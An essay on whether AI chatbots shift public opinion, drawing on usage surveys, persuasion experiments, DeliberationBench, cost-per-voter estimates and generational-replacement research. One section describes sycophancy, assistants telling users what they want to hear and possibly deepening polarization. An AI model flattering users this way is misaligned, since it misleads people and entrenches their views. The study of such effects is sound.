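About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, though the comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). In the same survey, from February 2026, 24% of adults used chatbots daily, 25% used them less often and 51% did not use them (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). About a third of adults under 50 were daily users, compared with 7% of those aged 65 or over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 3 adults under 50 say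 they use AI chatbots daily*, 2026). Among non-users, 60% said the reason was a lack of interest (The Next Web, 2026).

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, which is among the most common uses, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Only 13% of adults use them to get news, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Barnes's "companion", which would have to influence half of the people who tried it, therefore has few users to influence so far.

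Even the 13% may overstate interest in news. In an August 2025 survey, 2% of respondents said they often got news from AI chatbots, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*.

The frequency of conversations about politics, morality or religion is harder to estimate because usage studies tend to sort conversations by broad purpose. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, classes between 55% and 64% of conversations as personal, meaning that they weren't for work or coursework. Questions about abortion law and cooking could both fall into that category. Labels can also miss the moral content of a practical question. For example, a woman might ask how she and her brothers should share the care of their father, and any plan she gets will assume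 something about what children owe their parents.

People also seem to use AI for more parts of their lives over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that users started with a narrow set of tasks and gradually took up sensitive subjects such as health and mental health, which it suggests may be a sign of growing trust and reliance. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes a similar broadening towards reflective and personal topics. Another possible explanation is that newer models give better answers on these subjects.

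### Who chooses to discuss politics with an AI

People who choose to have a conversation may differ from people who don't, which researchers call self-selection. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, saw some evidence of this when they advertised conversations with a chatbot on Meta's platforms. One advertisement offered $1 for taking part, and of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Paid participants on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, were more willing to engage.

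Suppose that 10 people in a group of 100 are curious about road charges and would shift their views by 20 points after a conversation, while the other 90 would shift by 5. An experiment that paid all 100 to talk would find an average effect of 6.5 points. If nobody were paid and only the curious 10 talked, they would each still shift by 20 points, but the average across the whole group would be only 2.

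The ten who talk could also be committed supporters who want arguments to use against a colleague. Their support has little room to rise, and they may ask "Why are road charges a good idea?" and never hear the other side. A paid experiment can therefore overstate or understate the effect of voluntary conversations, and it will nearly always overstate how many people have them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that it is unclear how far people will voluntarily have long, information-dense discussions with AI.

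### What an assistant does when nobody tells it to persuade

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, came closer to everyday use by changing the models very little. In the policy conversations, they instructed the models only not to reveal which model or company the participant was talking to. The 4,088 American participants were paid volunteers, but the researchers asked them to explore their own views and treat the AI as a discussion partner. Each participant got one of six widely used models and one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead, as a control.

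The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said that talking to the AI had changed their views. Ratings on a 0-to-10 scale changed by an average of 0.94 points on questions about US politics and 1.30 points on questions about how AI chatbots should behave.

On a 0–100 scale these would be 9.4 and 13 points, but unlike the effects in the persuasion experiments, they count every change as positive, whichever way it went. If one person goes up by 10 points and another goes down by 10, the average size of the change is 10, though the average opinion hasn't moved. People also tend to give slightly different numbers when asked twice, and this measure counts those differences too. Hewitt and colleagues call the changes modest next to those that models produce when told to persuade.

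Of the 65 proposals, 36 were about AI itself, such as whether chatbots should be as humanlike as possible or whether users should be free to have romantic relationships with them. Ratings changed most on these. The psychedelics measure in Massachusetts also suggested that conversation has more effect on questions people haven't spent years arguing about. But people without a settled opinion tend to give less consistent ratings even without a conversation, which would inflate the 1.30.

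To judge whether the models' influence was good or bad, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with deliberative polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People can accept this process as fair without first agreeing on what conclusions it should reach. Hewitt and colleagues used four such polls from 2019 to 2023 that had covered the same 65 proposals.

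Conversations with AI tended to shift support for proposals in the same direction as the deliberative polls did. The match is unlikely to be chance, and it did not appear among people who had talked with a chatbot about travel, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain it. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the influence of these models is broadly desirable.

This is among the most encouraging findings in research on AI persuasion, but it isn't conclusive. As the researchers acknowledge, two processes can move opinion in the same direction for different reasons. The organisers also have to choose what goes into the briefing materials. If the models were trained on the same kind of mainstream expert writing that the organisers drew on, the models and the materials would push people towards the same conclusions even where the experts were wrong.

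Deliberation with fellow citizens brought people closer together, but talking with an AI did not appear to. On the 0–10 scale, deliberation reduced the spread of opinions (the standard deviation) by 0.13 and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31. After conversations with AI, the spread grew by about 0.1 and the gap between the parties did not measurably change. The growth in spread was not clearly larger than in the control group, so it may partly come from asking people twice.

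### Why it matters that the models push the same way

The six models came from six companies, but Hewitt and colleagues found no overall difference in how they changed people's opinions. Participants did notice differences in the conversations. For example, they rated DeepSeek's model as accurate and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 lower marks on most qualities.

The similarity is less certain than it sounds, because only about 43 people discussed each of the 12 topics with each of the six models, too few to detect anything but large differences. The result is at least plausible, though, since research on AI writing help that Hewitt and colleagues cite also found that models' political biases are highly correlated.

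Models differ in how well they persuade people when told to. In an August 2025 experiment reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had four models argue that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of people who supported this by 22.4 percentage points and Grok 4 by 18.8. The researchers also told some models to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the large UK study. This made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so the finding that more facts mean more persuasion doesn't hold for every model.

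For a whole population, though, a common direction can matter more than strength. Imagine six assistants, each with a sixth of all users:

| What the six assistants do | Shift in the average opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| All six move their users 2 points the same way | 2 |
| Each moves its users 5 points; four push one way and two the other | 1.7 |
| Each moves its users 5 points; three push each way | 0 |

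Weakly persuasive assistants that lean the same way shift the average view more than strongly persuasive ones that lean in different directions. Their influence is also harder to detect. If two friends ask different assistants about a new law and get opposite answers, they will probably notice and look elsewhere. If they get the same answer, each will treat the other's answer as confirmation, though both may come from similar training data. Switching to another assistant wouldn't help, and researchers who compared users of different assistants would find no difference in their views.

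The common direction could still be right. Good encyclopedias mostly agree because they describe the same facts, and the match with deliberative polls suggests that the models may agree for a similar reason. But competition between the models' makers won't correct the mistakes their models share.

### Assistants that agree too much

An assistant can also leave people more convinced of what they already believed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might explain why conversations with AI did not reduce polarization, though their data could not confirm this. Participants in a deliberative poll have to listen to people who disagree with them, whereas an agreeable assistant may give both supporters and opponents a little encouragement.

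If they are right, supporters and opponents move further apart, and both are probably harder to persuade afterwards. This seems at first to make it less likely that a population's views will change slowly, since people who keep hearing that they are right have little reason to change their minds.

The effect of an assistant's agreement depends on when the agreement starts. If persuasion fades partly because friends and news sources support a person's old opinion, an assistant that goes along with whatever she said last would support her new one. Sycophancy could then preserve a change that began elsewhere, such as in an earlier conversation with the same assistant. Measuring this would mean following people who keep using an agreeable assistant after it or someone else has persuaded them of something.

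Writing help could work in a similar way. In the four countries *How People Use ChatGPT* covers, writing was the largest category of work conversations, at 28% to 42%. A woman who asks for a letter opposing a new housing development will probably get a few arguments she hadn't thought of. She reads them, signs the letter and may have to defend them at a meeting, though she never asked what to believe. People mostly ask for help arguing for what they already think, so this probably strengthens opinions more often than it reverses them. It could still shape a writer's opinion when she has none and the assistant has to pick a side. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan note in *Can AI persuade us?* that using AI can shift people's views and their confidence in them even when the system isn't trying to persuade anyone.

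### Attention as the bottleneck

Simon accepts that AI is persuasive in experiments, but he thinks getting people's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill.

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI did not have the large effect on the 2024 elections that many people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) likewise expects that most people will continue to consume little political news, and that AI will reinforce their existing habits more than it transforms them.

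Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to put a price on attention. They divide persuasion into two steps, because a person has to receive a message before she can accept it. In their experiments, which used versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025, AI was about as good as campaign videos at the second step. After about five weeks, each had raised support for the immigration policy by roughly 5 percentage points. They then worked out what it would cost to reach people outside an experiment:

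| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting gain in support (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot advertised on Meta, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Simon gives the range for AI as $48 to $75. AI is cheaper on these figures, but the comparison depends almost entirely on Chen, Kalla and colleagues' assumption that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its experimental effect in the real world, where people can ignore it, while a chatbot keeps 100%. The 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. The median guess was 14%, which would cut the cost of persuading a voter by advertising from $100 to about $7. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost between about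 $340 and $530 per voter. The researchers warn that they may be overstating what chatbots would achieve.

Few votes could be gained at any price. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, enough to produce about 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce an estimated 57,000 votes, or one for every 2,300 people who saw it.

More persuasive models help only with the second step. In the newer experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, AI raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video, and opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9. These are immediate effects, and the conversations presumably took longer than the videos, which ran for a minute at most. But even a chatbot that was twice as persuasive would only halve the cost per voter, and 99 in 100 people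 who see the advertisement would still never start a real conversation.

### Assistants that already have people's attention

Simon's objection applies well to a campaign that has to find an audience, but less well to whoever controls an assistant that a quarter of American adults already open every day. In the cost study, running the model cost only about $0.05 per conversation, and nearly all the rest of the money went on finding someone to talk to. Without that expense, the study's assumed 5-point gain would imply a cost of $0.05 / 0.05 = $1 per persuaded voter.

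Chen, Kalla and Le worry that if people come to treat AI systems as authoritative sources on politics, someone who gains control of the systems could use that reliance for mass persuasion. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, an otherwise sceptical paper, makes a related exception for governments that control AI development and could build their preferred story into the systems.

Sceptics can still fairly object that someone who opens an assistant to plan dinner would be annoyed if it brought up immigration policy, and would not sit through nine minutes of closely packed facts about it. The relevant audience for explicit political persuasion is therefore the people who bring up politics themselves, and the survey figures on news suggest that they are a small minority.

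One can put these numbers into the formula for a whole population. Suppose that the 13% of American adults who get news from chatbots each ask once about some new question, and that every popular assistant leans the same way on it. Since nobody has told the assistants to persuade, let each conversation move people by 3 points, about a third of the average in the UK study. This is a guess, because DeliberationBench measured the size of people's changes rather than a common shift. If 14% of the effect lasts, as in the ten-month follow-up, the result is

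0.13 × 3 × 0.14 ≈ 0.05 points.

No opinion poll could detect that. Repetition might change the picture, depending on how conversations combine. The table applies two of the possibilities from the previous section to people who start at 40, and adds a larger audience, the 24% of adults who use chatbots daily:

| What happens | 13% of adults reached | 24% of adults reached |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation, months later | 0.05 points | 0.10 points |
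| One a month for ten years; each only renews the last | 0.15 points | 0.28 points |
| One a month for ten years; each closes 0.7% of the remaining distance | 4.4 points | 8.2 points |

Doubling the audience only doubles the result, while the last two rows differ about thirtyfold. A shift of 4 or 8 points across a country would be a real change in public opinion, caused by assistants that nobody had told to persuade anyone.

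The last row requires people to discuss the same policy with an AI every month for ten years, which hardly anyone will do. An assumption that recurs in practical conversations, such as how far to trust experts or what children owe their parents, could come up that often without anyone choosing to discuss it. People's limited attention would then be much less of a constraint. But an assumption made in passing may move people far less than 3 points, and its effect is difficult to test because researchers can't assign people a conversation about something that neither side mentions.

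## Generational replacement: two historical cases and the first cohorts to grow up with AI

The estimates so far all depend on AI changing adults' minds. Even if adults keep their views, a population's beliefs can change through cohort replacement, in which younger people with different views take the place of older ones.

The sociologist Karl Mannheim argued in the 1920s that each generation meets its society's culture afresh, and that the impressions people form in youth tend to stay with them as their natural picture of the world. The demographer Norman Ryder applied the idea to whole populations. In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (Ryder, 1985), first published in 1965, he called the constant turnover of generations "demographic metabolism" and wrote that new cohorts may threaten a society's stability but also give it a chance to change. Firebaugh points out in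 *Where does social change come from* that people tend to attribute changes in public opinion to people changing their minds, and forget that the people who make up the public also change.

### Separating replacement from changes of mind

To tell the two apart, researchers need surveys that asked the same question years apart and recorded when each person was born. Keskintürk (2026), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, explains how to do the calculation. A population's average view is the average of its cohorts' views, weighted by their size:

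average view = Σ s × m

Here s is a cohort's share of the adult population, m is that cohort's average view, and Σ means adding up over all cohorts. Let s₀ and m₀ be the values in an earlier survey and s₁ and m₁ those in a later one. The change between the surveys is then C + W + R, where:

- C is the effect of replacement. It is the sum of (s₁ − s₀) × m₀ for cohorts in both surveys, plus s₁ × m₁ for cohorts that have since reached adulthood, minus s₀ × m₀ for cohorts that have died out.
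- W is within-cohort change, the sum of s₀ × (m₁ − m₀) for cohorts in both surveys.
- R is the interaction between them, the sum of (s₁ − s₀) × (m₁ − m₀) for cohorts in both surveys. It is positive if the cohorts that gain in share also move up the scale.

An invented population with three cohorts makes this easier to follow:

| Cohort | Share in first survey | Average view | Share in second survey | Average view |
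|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 25% | 30 | – | – |
| Middle | 75% | 50 | 70% | 54 |
| Youngest | – | – | 30% | 70 |

The population's average rises 13.8 points, from 45 to 58.8. Most of the rise comes from replacement, which doesn't require anybody to change their mind: −0.05 × 50 + 0.30 × 70 − 0.25 × 30 = 11 points. The middle cohort's change of mind adds 0.75 × 4 = 3 points, and the interaction subtracts 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points.

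Keskintürk applies the method in five-year steps to Americans' support for laws against interracial marriage, which fell from 36.7% in the early 1970s to 16.4% in the early 1990s. Adding up the steps, replacement accounts for 11.4 of those 20.3 percentage points and within-cohort change for 9.1, but the shares varied a lot over time. Replacement caused almost all of the decline between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, while within-cohort change caused most of it a decade later.

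This calculation divides up the change in views but doesn't identify its causes. It assumes, among other things, that people's views don't affect how long they live or whether they answer surveys, and that the views of one cohort don't depend on the size of another. That last assumption could easily be false. If parents give up a prejudice because their grown-up children argue with them, the calculation counts this as within-cohort change, although it happened because a new cohort arrived. The same would be true if teenagers picked up an idea from an AI and then persuaded their parents of it.

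### Postmaterialist values in Western Europe

The best-known case of generational change in values comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. His 1971 paper *The Silent Revolution in Europe* suggested that the basic priorities of Western Europeans were changing from one generation to the next. Surveys had asked people to choose their country's two most important goals from a list of four. Inglehart used "materialist" for those who chose maintaining order and fighting rising prices, "postmaterialist" for those who chose free speech and more say in government decisions, and "mixed" for everyone else.

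In 1970 materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or over in six countries (Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands). Among those under 25, postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists.

Inglehart's explanation was that people care most about whatever is scarce, and that they mostly keep the priorities they form before adulthood. Older Europeans had grown up when survival was uncertain, while the young had known only prosperity and the welfare state. Another possibility was that people become more materialist as they age. In that case the young of 1970 would end up like their grandparents, and society would not change. A single survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

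*Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) examined 35 years of surveys. The cohorts had not become more materialist with age, and most had become slightly less so. In the six countries combined, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 postmaterialists were slightly more numerous.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to replacement. Paul Abramson and Inglehart calculated how average views would have changed if the adults of 1970 had never died and no younger people had joined them. They gave each cohort the views it actually held in later surveys but kept it at its 1970 size, so any change in the average had to come from people changing their minds. In data up to 1984, this hypothetical population showed no trend towards postmaterialism, while the real one did.

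Tormos (2012), in *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, extended the test to 1999 and reached a different conclusion. His index subtracts the percentage of materialists from the percentage of postmaterialists, so it runs from −100 to 100. He estimated from trend lines that 63% to 76% of the rise in the index came from people changing their minds.

That result depends on fitting a straight line through a bumpy series. Every cohort became more materialist when inflation was high in the late 1970s and early 1980s, then less so as prices settled. The low scores early on make the line steeper than the change between the first survey and the last. The cohort scores and sizes that Tormos reports make it possible to compare those two surveys directly, and the answer is almost the reverse:

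| Comparison | Rise in the index | Rise in the imaginary population | Share due to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line, 1970–1984 | 0.6 a year | No trend | All |
| Trend line, 1970–1999 | 26.8 | 16.9 to 20.5 | 24–37% |
| 1970 and 1999 surveys only | 15.3 | About 4 | About 74% |

Even the 4 points in the last row are doubtful, since they come from the two oldest cohorts, who had almost disappeared from the survey by 1999. The 24% is probably also too low, because in three of his four versions Tormos removed the oldest cohorts once few of their members were left. Those cohorts were the most materialist, so removing them raises the average even if nobody changes their mind.

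Neither straight lines nor end points give the one correct answer, but the disagreement is less deep than it looks, because individual change and generational replacement behaved differently over time. People born between 1926 and 1935 went from −42 on the index in 1981 to −14 in 1989, and were back at −31 by 1999, so adults clearly could change their answers a lot and then partly change them back. Replacement kept pushing in one direction for thirty years, and Tormos himself expects it to remain a steady source of change in the long run.

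The importance of generational replacement also differed between countries. *Generational Replacement and Value Change in Eight West European Societies* (Abramson and Inglehart, 1992) found that it was the main cause of the trend in France, Italy and Ireland and one of several causes in Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark. In Belgium, where values hardly changed, it may have prevented a shift towards materialism.

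Some researchers doubt that these questions measure deep values. "Fighting rising prices" is one of the four goals, so people will pick it more often when prices are rising. That would explain some of the swings, but not the large and lasting gap between cohorts who answered in the same year.

The trend was already nearing its end by 2006. Europeans born after 1965 were no more postmaterialist than those born in the two decades after the war. Inglehart attributes this to rising inequality, youth unemployment and welfare cuts. Generational replacement changes a population only while the people coming of age differ from the people dying, so he expected the shift to end once the last pre-war cohorts had died.

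### Americans' views of same-sex relationships

American attitudes to homosexuality shifted faster, and more of the shift came from living adults changing their minds. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) uses nearly 40,000 answers to a question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. The question comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The survey didn't ask about same-sex marriage until the late 1980s, so this older question gives a longer record.

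The share of people who answered "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute 58% of the rise to people changing their minds and 37% to replacement. (They give the total rise as 37 percentage points, but their other figures imply about 47.) Earlier studies they cite, including some on same-sex marriage, also found both kinds of change.

They used a method developed by Firebaugh, which is simpler than Keskintürk's. It fits a straight-line relationship between people's answers, the survey year and their birth year. Within-cohort change is the effect of one survey year multiplied by the number of years between the first and last surveys. Replacement is the effect of one birth year multiplied by how much later the average respondent was born in the last survey than in the first. The two parts don't add up exactly to the total change because the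 real changes don't follow straight lines.

| Period | Total change (percentage points) | Within cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | About 17 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | About 27 | 21.0 | 8.2 |

Average public opinion barely changed until 1991 because two trends nearly cancelled out. Newer cohorts were more accepting than those they replaced, while existing cohorts were becoming less accepting. Anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the start of a large change. The same could happen with AI, so a decade of flat opinion polls would not prove that AI was having no effect on young people.

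After 1991, adults already in the population began to move in the same direction as the newcomers, and then moved much faster. Within-cohort change went from −0.3 to +1.3 percentage points a year, while change from replacement rose only from about 0.3 to 0.5.

Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest several reasons. Activists and journalists increasingly treated gay rights as a matter of civil rights rather than religious morality. More people learned that a friend, relative or colleague was gay, and states began to legalize same-sex marriage. The study can't show how much each mattered. Unlike a conversation with a stranger, these influences all kept affecting people day after day. For example, someone whose sister had come out would keep seeing her at family dinners.

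No calculation can fully separate the effects of growing older, living in a certain period and belonging to a certain cohort, because a person's age is the survey year minus their birth year. This problem affects most research on cohorts, and here it means that some of the effect of ageing ends up in both columns. Cohorts also differ partly because of who belongs to them. When Kranjac and Wagmiller allowed for changes in education, religious attendance and other characteristics of the population, the estimated effect of replacement over the full period fell by 46%.

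### How settled are adults' opinions?

The idea that people's views form early and then harden fits much of everyday experience. According to *Historical Statistics of the United States*, wars, depressions "and even the advent of television" seem to have a lifelong effect on people who come of age at the time. Davis (2010) examined 178 questions from the General Social Survey in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement* and concluded that cohort replacement was by far the strongest driver of change, and that ageing seldom influenced attitudes.

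The impressionable-years model has two main alternatives. In the first, adults respond to present conditions whatever they learned as children, so differences between generations should disappear as everyone lives through the same events. In the second, which Tormos prefers, early experience matters most but people keep learning throughout their lives. He gives the example of people who grew up under authoritarian governments and later adapted their views to democracy.

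Repeated surveys of different people can't show what happens to any one person. Researchers need panel studies, which question the same people several times. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used panels from the General Social Survey, which interviewed people three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

Suppose someone gives a different answer in the second interview than in the first. If she has really changed her mind, her third answer should be closer to the second. If she has a settled opinion and her answers merely wobble around it, the first and second answers should be equally good guides to the third. Kiley and Vaisey expressed this as:

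expected third answer = α + φ × β × second answer + (1 − φ) × β × first answer

In this equation, α is a constant, β is how strongly earlier answers predict the third one, and φ is the weight on the second answer. A φ of 0.5 means that the two earlier answers are equally informative, which suggests settled opinions. A φ closer to 1 means that changes in people's answers are more lasting. About 40% of the 183 questions showed no evidence of lasting change, and most of the others showed only weak evidence. Some questions about gay rights were among those with stronger evidence.

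Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, then used a different method to test the same questions one panel at a time, which gave 536 sets of answers. The model with settled opinions fitted better in 71% of them, the model with lasting changes fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Opinions on gender, civil liberties and trust in other people were especially stable. Lasting change was most common in behaviours such as going to church or to a bar.

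If most adults have settled opinions, this would help explain why a persuasive conversation changes their answers but most of the change fades over the following months. Children who have no opinion yet would be different, because they have no earlier one to return to.

The panels don't prove quite that much, however. Vaisey and Kiley write that most of these opinions form before adulthood, but the study included no children. Its data show that adults' opinions were stable over about four years, and we can't tell from that when they became stable. Four years is also a short time to look for slow change. Kranjac and Wagmiller's 27 points of within-cohort change over 45 years average only 2.4 points every four years, and a survey could easily miss a shift of that size on most questions.

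The studies also can't show how many people changed, because, as Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025) point out in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, this kind of research cannot distinguish a small change in many people from a large change in a few. Stephen Vaisey co-wrote all three papers, so this is partly a criticism of his own work. The stability might also depend on circumstances. Vaisey and Kiley note that major public events occasionally change adults' minds for good. The people in these panels had no AI to talk to every day between 2006 and 2014, so their stability may not tell us much about people who have one.

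### Replacement compared with one conversation

Suppose that adulthood lasts 60 years, so that one-sixtieth of adults die each year and an equal number of young people take their place. If the newcomers' average view is 20 points higher than that of the people they replace, the population's average rises by

20 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.33 points a year,

although nobody has been converted. This is a realistic pace. In Kranjac and Wagmiller's data, replacement raised acceptance of same-sex relationships by about 0.39 percentage points a year. A gap of 20 points isn't extreme either. In 1970 the oldest European cohort scored −52 on the postmaterialism index and the youngest +4, which would be a gap of 28 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

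Now suppose instead that an AI has one persuasive conversation with 30% of adults, and that each keeps the 1.9 points that remained in the ten-month follow-up. The average rises by 0.3 × 1.9 = 0.57 points. Even if the effect never fades any further, the listeners eventually die and take their new opinions with them:

| Years later | Shift from replacement (points) | Shift from the conversation (points) |
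|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 20 | 0 |

Replacement has a larger effect than the single conversation in less than two years. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of conversation, since people can have more than one and can pass on what they come to believe. The assumed 20-point gap is a larger problem, because young people would differ from their elders even without AI, and only the part of the gap that AI causes should count as its effect. If that part were 2 points, replacement would take about 13 years to exceed the effect of the single conversation, and after 60 years AI would have moved the average by 2 points.

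So the important unknown is how much growing up with AI makes people differ from older generations. According to Inglehart, economic security produced a very large gap between generations, but it affected nearly everything in a child's life. It isn't obvious that conversational software would have a comparable effect.

### The first cohorts to grow up with AI

A child can now ask an AI to explain her homework, settle an argument or keep her company. But ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and children who were 12 then are now 15 or 16. Nobody has yet gone through all of the impressionable years with a chatbot to talk to, let alone reached middle age afterwards.

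No study has yet followed children's beliefs over years of using AI. The persuasion experiments and the panel research on settled opinions both recruited adults. Heavy use by children would not by itself show that AI influences their beliefs. A girl who uses a chatbot every evening to check her algebra may never discuss a moral question with it, while her friend may ask it only a few questions a year, all about whether God exists.

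In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed a mock language model to 1,530 American adults from four generations. Gen Z, here aged 18 to 26, trusted it less than older people did, even though they have used such technology from an early age. They also rated it as less competent, less humanlike and less conscious, and thought its answers less accurate.

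Gen Z's scepticism about AI should ease the worry that a generation will believe whatever a chatbot says, because people in the conspiracy-theory experiments who trusted AI less also changed their minds less. If Gen Z stays sceptical for life, generational replacement will gradually make the population less trusting of AI.

But a single survey of four generations has the same problem as the European survey of 1970. The young people might be sceptical because of when they grew up, because they are young, or because they have used chatbots enough to know their mistakes. Their trust could rise with age or as the systems improve. Even the youngest were in their mid-teens or older when ChatGPT appeared, so they remember a time before it, unlike today's six-year-olds.

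Less trust doesn't necessarily mean less influence, since younger adults use chatbots far more than older adults do. If they have five times as many conversations and each changes their views half as much, the total effect could still be two and a half times as large. This assumes that the effects of separate conversations add up, which isn't known.

Trust in a chatbot's facts may also differ from openness to its values. Cohn and colleagues found that baby boomers were more likely to check what the system told them about medicines and health disorders, and Gen Z more likely to check what it said about cooking. Perhaps people check what matters to them in daily life. A wrong recipe is easy to notice because the cake doesn't rise. But when a teenager asks how to tell her friend that she can't keep a promise, the advice she gets rests on an assumption about promises that she can't look up. She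 may adopt that assumption even if she thinks chatbots are often wrong.

People of all generations found the system more humanlike and more accurate when it spoke its answers aloud as well as showing them as text. Whether it called itself "I" or "the system" made no general difference. If children mostly talk with AI by voice, today's ratings of text chatbots may underestimate how much they will believe what AI tells them.

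### Parents, schools and friends

An AI that tries to shape a child's values has strong competition. Parents have years of her attention before she can type, and they decide where she lives, whom she meets and often whether she may use a chatbot. Teachers see her almost every day. Friends can make an opinion embarrassing or admirable, which an AI can't easily do.

Normally, these influences keep generations fairly similar. If children copied their parents exactly, replacement would change nothing. Large gaps between cohorts arise when most children experience something their parents did not experience at the same age, such as post-war prosperity or television. AI could be another such experience, and the popular assistants might share similar leanings.

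But today's parents also use AI. If both generations pick up the same assumption from it, the gap between them may stay small, and the change will show up in surveys mostly as adults changing their minds. Someone using the formula could then conclude that growing up with AI made little difference, even though AI had influenced both generations.

Teachers and friends compete with AI for influence over young people, but they can also spread its influence. A teacher who prepares lessons with an assistant passes on its choice of examples to thirty pupils, including those whose parents have forbidden chatbots. A teenager who gets an argument from an AI may repeat it at lunch, where it carries more weight because it comes from a friend. It would then be almost impossible to tell how much of her classmates' opinion came from AI. But a friend who laughs at an AI's advice may also undo the effect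 of a month of conversations with it.

Researchers could learn more if they started soon. School authorities that plan to introduce AI tutors could choose at random which schools get them first, and researchers could survey pupils in all the schools before, during and for years after the rollout. This would measure the effect of the tutors, though not of the chatbots that pupils in both groups use at home. If the remaining schools got the tutors only two years later, the delay might also be too short to produce a difference. But without a comparison like this, a gap between children born in 2005 and in 2015 will be hard to interpret, because the younger ones will have grown up with different schools, laws, jobs and wars as well as with AI.

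### Longer lives and faster AI

Generational change takes a long time even when the young are very different from their elders. Inglehart noted that the first children of an era of prosperity begin to enter the electorate only 15 or 20 years after it starts. A child born in the month ChatGPT came out will turn 18 in November 2040. People her age probably won't run governments, companies and courts until decades after that.

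Low birth rates slow the process further, as Abramson and Inglehart predicted in 1992 for the following two decades. If fewer young people come of age, they make up a smaller share of the adult population and have less effect on its average. Longer lives have a similar effect. With newcomers who again differ by 20 points:

| Length of adult life | Adults replaced each year | Shift a year (points) | Time to move 10 points |
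|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 1 in 60 | 0.33 | 30 years |
| 80 years | 1 in 80 | 0.25 | 40 years |
| 120 years | 1 in 120 | 0.17 | 60 years |

If medicine prevented most deaths from old age, generational replacement would almost stop. That would protect a population from new cohorts with strange values, but it would also make bad values harder to abandon. If adults had already picked up a mistaken belief from AI, society could no longer count on their grandchildren to replace them and drop it.

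Generational replacement may also be too slow to matter much if AI progresses very fast. In ten years, only about a sixth of adults would be replaced, which would move the average in the example by 3.3 points. If the most important decisions about AI are made within the next decade, people who are already adults will make nearly all of them. Replacement could then affect those decisions only indirectly, for instance if parents listened to their children.

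Rapid progress also makes it less likely that each cohort will be influenced in the same way. Europeans born in 1950 and 1955 grew up in much the same prosperity, but children who turn 12 five years apart may talk with entirely different AI systems, which might behave differently and push them in different directions. A steady shift over sixty years would require something in those systems to stay the same while nearly everything else changed. This could be a value that developers keep training into each new model, or one that newer models learn from what older ones wrote.

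## Who is believed: how ideas and sources gain and lose authority

Someone who adopts an opinion because of an argument may lose it as she forgets the argument or hears a better one against it. If she adopts it because she trusts the source, it can last as long as the trust does. Most people who know that the Earth goes round the Sun couldn't give the evidence for it. Their teachers presented it as settled, and they have never had a reason to weigh the arguments.

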